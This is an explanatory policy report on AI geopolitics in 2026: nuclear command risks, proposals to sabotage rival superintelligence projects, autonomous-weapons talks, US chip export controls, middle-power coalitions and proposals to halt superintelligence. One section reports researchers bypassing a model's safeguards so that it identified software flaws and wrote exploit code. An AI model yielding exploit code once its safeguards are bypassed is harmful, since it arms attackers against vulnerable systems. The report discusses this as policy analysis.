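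Even an accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If it gave one false alarm every 1,000 days and the chance of an attack on any day were one in 100,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real one. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a warning of five American missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Software trained only on sensor data might not have made that judgement.

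Leaders might also hand more of the launch decision to automated systems if they feared that an attack would kill them before they could respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. It was designed to allow a launch after the leadership had been killed, though officers in a bunker would still have had to give the final order. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker nuclear states that are falling behind.

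They also describe a danger that doesn't depend on automation. If a government thought a rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missiles, it might fear losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it could then be tempted to fire first. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to the defender. Even if he is right, a government that believes otherwise could still be tempted to fire first.

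Biden and Xi addressed part of this problem in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check compliance and didn't restrict AI in warning systems or war planning. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022, but Russia joined neither commitment.

In 2025, a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed the resolution, which isn't binding, so the nuclear powers could ignore it.

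New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, but these stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty didn't cover AI, but good information about the other side's forces makes a false warning easier to recognise. Wider talks are also going badly. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus.

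### What did the Shenzhen summit add?

Trump, Xi and Putin held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They talked for about 70 minutes, according to National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The leaders committed to UN reform, planned to supply more refined fuel, and objected to the International Criminal Court "abusing" its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

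The declaration contains nothing about AI, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, new limits on warheads or a date for the nuclear dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration's goals were modest and said nobody would be forced to comply.

The sentence on nuclear war was not new either. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States had agreed on it in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

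The summit was a missed opportunity on AI. One sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have repeated what China and the United States had already said and committed Russia to it for the first time. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed in their separate meeting that AI guardrails were good, and Bessent claimed they had gone further on military operations, but neither account included Putin.

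A treaty covering the nuclear arsenals of China, Russia and the United States looks distant. China has more than 600 warheads and sees little reason to accept limits while the other two each have over 5,000. Talks on nuclear risks could still cover AI without requiring China to give up any warheads.

### Would rivals sabotage a bid for superintelligence?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that if a country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They would have a strong reason to, because the country could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

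The rival could start with spying and then secretly corrupt the training process or damage the equipment. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's power supply and finally bomb its data centres. Each government would expect this response and so hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the great powers' position.

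Sabotage matters for other governments because it takes far fewer chips than building competing AI. China and Russia could both threaten to sabotage American projects, and Russia could do so without a frontier model of its own. In principle, such a threat could slow AI as much as an American law could.

But a government has to know when to act. Satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. A breakthrough might also come from better software running on existing machines. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A rival could therefore attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

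Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered their critics later in 2025. They argued that spies and insiders can reveal a lot about AI companies, many of which have weak security, and that a threat can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. The first point is convincing for now, given what Russian hackers took from Microsoft. It would weaken if laboratories protected their secrets better, which they have other good reasons to do.

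Escalation is a more serious problem. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, the United States would probably treat it as an act of war, so Americans might doubt that China would do it. Cyber sabotage carries less risk, but it may achieve less. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009–10, but Iran soon replaced them. Defenders of the theory reply that a government facing permanent domination would take much greater risks than usual. They may be right, but then the threat would be most believable when a major war was most likely.

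A developer could also spread its chips over many sites. If it divided a 100-day training run evenly among ten data centres and an attacker disabled three of them at the start, the other seven could finish in about 143 days, a delay of six weeks. But sites that work together share software and network connections, and malware that reached all ten could do more damage than bombing three. Using more sites would also give spies more places to look.

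For now, mutual sabotage is better understood as a danger that could grow than as a safeguard. No government appears to have publicly threatened to attack a rival's training run, and deterrence can't work properly if the rival doesn't know about the threat. War has already damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf, but Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the damage doesn't test whether threats of sabotage deter rivals. Fighting over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips to every leading developer, but it wouldn't test this either.

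### Who is blocking rules on autonomous weapons?

Most governments want new rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) counted 156 supporters in the committee a year earlier. The countries that stay out of such agreements include some with the most advanced weapons:

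| Decision | Support | Powers that opposed it or didn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Russia, Israel |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | China, Russia |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Russia, United States |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
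| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | China, Russia, United States |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the vote on autonomous weapons, and a United Nations meeting summary gives the one on military AI. Neither the resolutions nor the summit declarations are binding. Even so, support for the declarations fell sharply once the United States joined China in refusing to sign. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each government wants limits but worries that its rivals will ignore them.

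Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 members wanted a binding treaty when they met in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

Russia delayed the opening of the conference with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then got weaker. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the final night, they had given up on making it binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions",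 and both were gone by 3:30. Under the final text, government experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

Løvold supports a treaty and considers this a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The experts can recommend one, but Russia or the United States could block it again in 2028.

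Russia did most of the visible blocking on the last night, but its objections made less difference than that suggests. Løvold says the United States had also been weakening the text, so it might have refused a binding mandate even if Russia had accepted one.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To count, a weapon would have to meet several conditions, including that nobody could stop it after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on these terms without giving up much.

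The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could still discourage sales and make some weapons harder to justify publicly. But Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine, so that they could mine their borders. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if Russia kept using them and its neighbours felt they had to respond.

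## How far can Washington limit what other governments do?

The United States is one of 128 countries that can block a weapons treaty in Geneva, but far fewer have its power over chips and AI models. Washington can stop most foreign companies from selling advanced AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it cut off its allies' access to two American models overnight. It has had less success getting other governments to drop their own digital laws.

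### How does American law reach a factory in Taiwan?

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods that have never been in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, has several versions of the rule for different products and buyers.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy an AI processor from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs an American licence if the sale meets three conditions:

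1. The product is on the American control list. An AI processor is on the list if it is fast enough.
2. The product comes from American technology. TSMC's chip does, because engineers design it with American software and the plant uses American machines.
3. The rule covers the buyer or destination. It covers China, and also Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

The chip stays under American control even if another foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026).

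TSMC has good reason to comply. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, or cut it off from American parts by adding it to the Entity List, an export blacklist. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives without a licence.

Washington mostly relies on the Dutch government, however, to refuse export licences for ASML's lithography machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, says the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. A machine could meet the second condition just by containing a chip made with American tools, as almost any modern machine does. But Reuters reported that BIS had exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which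 had their own controls, and had not exempted equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

### What changed in November 2026?

Until November, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best chips could rent them abroad, as Megaspeed's customers did. BIS had advised that providing computing power wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as controls reduced sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

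The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule targeting remote access to GPUs on November 16, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will give restricted companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places.

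TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bits in each operation. Gomsa (2026) reproduces BIS's example, in which 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the 12 million threshold, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would reach it.

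The threshold is low enough to affect almost any large cluster. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips suitable for training China's most advanced models total about 1,600 times the threshold. But a company could still do useful work below it. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do this kind of arithmetic as fast as H100s. On 750 chips, that would take about five months. A company could also rent chips at several unconnected sites, which would be fine for serving users but awkward for a single training run.

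BIS will also require licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. The table shows how the rules combine:

| Advanced chips going to | American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German data centre with only European customers | No |
| A German data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to a Shanghai company | Yes |
| A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes |
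| An American company's site in Malaysia with only American customers | No, but the supplier must report each month |
| An American company's site in Malaysia that rents 2,000 H100s to a Shanghai company for AI training | Yes |

Suppliers have to check who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. The German data centre in the first row would need permission before it switched to the Shanghai customer. Sites that already rent more than the threshold to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

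US export rules treat some partners, such as the UAE, more favourably than others, such as Israel. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS presumes it will approve shipments to the UAE and exempts some companies there altogether. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli chip designers must already have individual approval from BIS to qualify for a status that lets foreign factories ship their advanced chips without a licence.

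BIS also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some model weights, but no one enforced it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it would have allowed small orders without a licence up to a limit more than twice the new threshold.

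### Could the new rule fail?

The rule could be vulnerable in court. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The bill passed the House but hasn't become law, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already banned renting these chips to Chinese companies. If a court agreed, many data centres would have broken the law while following what looked like official advice.

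The US government was also divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations fellow said he had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. According to *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that wants both strict controls and a trade truce may be generous with licences, especially since BIS will decide applications case by case.

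Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". Malaysia has reason to cooperate, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting if governments tolerate evasion. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

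### Why did two Anthropic models disappear in June?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that citizens of allied countries were not exempt. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported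 the shutdown the same night.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept America's allies from a capability they could get from China. But Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the order was reasonable.

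The government relented in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass as saying the department had been "safeguarding our security" while keeping America in the lead. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

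By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models, along with computing power to test them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". American law doesn't generally require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the export order had much the same effect as such a requirement.

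Foreign governments seem to have done little in public, and none appears to have retaliated. On June 23, while Fable 5 was still offline, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance, according to RANE (2026). They may have seen the order as a brief mistake, or decided that they needed American technology too much to object.

### What do countries promise when they join Pax Silica?

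The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Britain, Israel, India and the UAE have also signed. The signatories agree to cooperate on supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology, but the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't require any member to change its export laws or buy American chips.

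The EU was late to join Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, because its members disagreed. France initially opposed joining. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that France and several other member states asked whether membership could limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted Europe to present a united front to Washington. The member states' ambassadors approved the plan to join in early June, without a debate in the European Parliament, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026).

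That month, nearly three dozen countries also signed an American declaration that favours economic growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that signed could still pass a strict AI law, but American diplomats could remind it of its promise.

In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the declaration's 35 signatories. Brookings says the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had also joined. But the draft doesn't name China, so it could also apply to a project that Europe and Japan set up without Washington.

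Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter. Expelling a country from a non-binding agreement would be a mild punishment, so the strength of the threat would depend mostly on what else Washington could withhold, such as chip licences.

### Can tariffs change foreign AI rules?

In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. Bloomberg had reported in April that the US mission to the EU was pressing the European Commission to drop its code of practice for AI developers. In December, the US trade representative named nine European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept acting against American technology companies.

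Canada had already dropped its digital tax under similar pressure, but the EU has been harder to sway. It fined Google €2.95 billion less than two weeks after Trump's threat, published the code of practice and began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The EU did delay its rules for high-risk AI, but France, Germany and many European companies also wanted the delay, so American pressure was probably only part of the reason.

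Washington has also threatened tariffs to bring chip production home. Gibson Dunn (2026) cites reports that Lutnick wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States and threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent otherwise. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February 2026 that moving that much was impossible. According to Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026), the chip tariff Trump imposed in January was 25 percent and covered only a narrow group of chips. It exempted chips for American data centres, which would otherwise have paid much of the cost.

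Courts can also limit tariffs. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's broadest tariffs didn't authorise them. The ruling didn't affect the chip tariff, which relies on another law. That law requires an investigation first, so it is less useful for sudden threats.

### Could Congress make allies match American controls?

One of the Senate bills that ETV Bharat describes would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The simplest way would be to end the exemption in the foreign direct product rule. ASML would then need American as well as Dutch permission to sell many of its machines to China.

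The EU could forbid ASML to obey American restrictions, using a 1996 law called the blocking statute, which bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. But when the EU applied the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total and other large companies left Iran anyway, because they couldn't risk losing access to American banks and customers. ASML would be in an even weaker position because its EUV light sources come from San Diego.

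Other bills would restrict the president. One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for a president to trade chips for concessions on other subjects. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some of these licences easier to get.

### What are the limits of this power?

A threat to withhold chips works only on customers that still want them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. When Washington eased its licensing policy a few months later, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Export controls still slow China down, because Huawei can't make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. But they also push Chinese companies that might otherwise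 have bought American chips to buy from Huawei, and Washington will have less leverage over China if those companies never switch back.

The United States also needs its allies' products. In a January 2026 proclamation (Federal Register, 2026), Trump cited a finding that the country can't make enough chips or advanced lithography and etching tools to meet its own demand. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use what they supply as a weapon, since that would invite a confrontation. Even if these allies make no threats, American officials have to consider that weakening ASML or SK Hynix could delay American data centres.

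Cutting off users can also drive them to other suppliers. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. By October, the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package from Germany. Frontier AI is much harder to replace than email. A government could keep a downloaded model ready in case of another suspension like June's, but it would probably still run the model on American-designed chips.

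## Can middle powers gain influence by acting together?

The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India together have a larger economy than the United States, and their companies make many of the machines, materials and memory chips that American AI depends on. But they mostly run separate AI programmes and decide separately what to export. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* He isn't a neutral judge, because his government benefits from bargaining with them individually, but most plans for cooperation still have to deal with his objection.

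### Buying industrial AI together

Brookings proposed in September 2026 that Europe, Japan and South Korea work together on robots and industrial systems. They would share large training runs, chips, testing and some data, perhaps starting with Japan's Noetra. Each country would keep control of its own applications. Members would get access in return for what they contributed. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single government could block them.

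Brookings estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but acknowledges that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The main public programmes of the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India add up to about $24 billion, most of it spread over several years. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and at that rate they would spend $24 billion in less than two weeks. A joint European bond could raise more, but changing the EU's budget requires every member state to agree, and opponents would probably challenge the borrowing in court.

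Governments have far more to spend as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year. If they committed 1 percent of that to AI systems from member countries, companies would have €20 billion of orders a year, twice the total public money for the gigafactories. A company can borrow against a binding order, and early customers such as hospitals and power grids would give it data to improve its product. But much of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so even 1 percent would be ambitious. World trade rules also limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, though exceptions for security might cover power grids and telecoms.

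Brookings compares two earlier European projects. Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, which was meant to create a European cloud, never produced a serious rival to the American cloud companies. It had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver.

If the Brookings plan worked, its members would have more say over AI safety in their own hospitals and power grids, but little say over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a frontier model.

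### What would a shared frontier model cost?

A more ambitious plan is for several democracies to build a frontier model of their own. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States and 1,079,000 in the United States. These figures must leave out most of the world's AI chips, but the ratio of nearly 14 to one helps explain why the blueprint proposes that countries build together.

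Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would pay for three million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $25 billion would buy teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht warns that his chip figures could be "off by a lot".

The cost is high but not impossible, at $125 billion a year, or about 0.7 percent of the EU's economic output. Three million Blackwell chips would equal about 7.5 million H100s, more than the five leading American developers combined were using at the end of 2025. But American developers' computing power is growing quickly. If Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate for sales of new compute, Anthropic alone would reach 7.5 million by the end of 2027, years before the project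 was finished.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Without Japan and South Korea, the group would still have ASML's lithography machines but would lack most of the world's supply of photoresist and high-bandwidth memory. Washington could also offer a member data centres and easier access to chips in return for leaving. To discourage this, Leicht proposes that governments commit most of their money in advance, in a way that a departing member couldn't undo.

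The project would also need American permission to buy its chips, and its engineers would want American coding agents at least until they had built their own. Leicht told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, and that the project probably won't happen.

### Using American models and making America need you

Leicht's first choice is for middle powers to make good use of other countries' models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the paper acknowledges some hard problems, including how to get lasting guarantees of access to foreign models and how to support citizens if income shifts from workers to owners and to the countries that build AI.

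Adoption alone makes the access problem worse. A country that reorganised its hospitals around an American model would suffer more from a suspension like the one in June 2026 than a country that had barely used it. Leicht proposes that countries also make themselves useful to the United States. If an American model designs a new medicine, someone still has to test it and build a plant to make it, and European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work.

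Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, proposes that middle powers bargain harder. They would supply chips and chipmaking equipment in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, and turn to China if the United States refused. But ASML can't make EUV machines without American light sources, and Taiwan would be reluctant to strengthen China, the country most likely to attack it. Forethought also suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal, but it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to them.

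### Small groups and go-betweens

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), written for Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends that countries with complementary strengths work together in small groups. Its example is photonics, which uses light to carry data between AI chips. France's Soitec makes the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes the wafers, and Sweden's Sivers and America's Lumentum make lasers. No country controls the whole chain, so each has a reason to treat the others well. But the example shows companies trading with each other, and one of the four is American. Governments would find it harder to agree on when to withhold these products.

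Countries don't necessarily gain more power to stop production by acting together, because one missing part is enough to stop it. The Netherlands could stop sales of EUV machines without any partners. Partners can share the burden of American retaliation or stop the buyer from switching suppliers. If five countries make the same component, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of withstanding a year of American pressure, the chance that all five hold out is only 33 percent. One defector might be enough to keep American factories running. A group built around a single monopoly is more likely to hold out, because only the monopolist has to keep refusing.

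A middle power can also try to stay on good terms with both superpowers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the secrecy and complexity of AI systems make this more valuable. The United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their models, so they may come to rely on audits and certificates from countries that both trust. Tran thinks Singapore is well placed for this because it cooperates with both on particular projects and already has a respected framework for AI governance. India took a different approach when it hosted the G20 in 2023, steering the discussion of AI toward development and inclusion, and negotiators later adopted that language.

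Tran's third example, South Korea, shows how fragile this position is. Seoul put off choosing a side and won American waivers for its companies' chip plants in China, but Washington later replaced the waivers with yearly approvals. The State Department's draft warning against joining "duplicative initiatives" would make it even harder to act as a go-between. Singapore's approach seems the most promising, because a neutral tester could be useful to both superpowers even if they agreed on little else.

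### Who would enforce a halt to superintelligence?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, thinks that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that building it could lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan for a halt. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council.

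The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so small hidden clusters wouldn't pose much of a threat at first. Better algorithms could make them more dangerous, so the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

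Middle powers would have to give up most of their national models, because the limit on training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips that India promised the AI company Sarvam for six months could do 25 times as much computing as that limit allows. Countries could keep using existing AI systems.

In return, they would help with enforcement, without which the halt wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up after six months if only the United States paused, and someone else might catch up after a couple of years if China paused too. Intelligence agencies and police in member countries would look for existing chips. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could help track new chips and the machines that make them. The council could admit other countries with leverage over AI development, and these four would have a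 strong claim to a seat. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip plants and cloud access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

Another proposal would let middle powers start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30 percent of world GDP but only about 9 percent of world population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

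Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. If a country crossed a research limit set in advance, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then with broad embargoes, and finally by cutting off all economic ties. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

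This plan has serious weaknesses. American and Chinese companies could keep training on the chips they already have, while members would feel the retaliation immediately. The United States could pressure members one at a time. Heavy penalties for leaving would help hold the group together but make governments more reluctant to join. Sanctions would work best early, because a superpower that thought it was about to build superintelligence might accept a few years of isolation. By then, members might have only the threat of force left, and using force against a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war.

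### When would a superpower choose to pause?

Middle powers would have an easier task if the superpowers wanted to stop racing toward superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when they would. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race or to pause and make superintelligence safe. A country gets 1 point if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W is how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries lose C points.

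The model assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. Racing against a rival that has paused also improves a country's chance of winning. The size of that boost is B = 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and who can build it. If P is a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside its rival when

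C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

and pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.

For two equally matched countries, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Assumptions | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
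| Loser keeps some benefit (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. In between, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable inspections could lead both to pause. In an unequal race where the leader had a 95 percent chance of winning and C were 2, the leader would pause and the follower would race.

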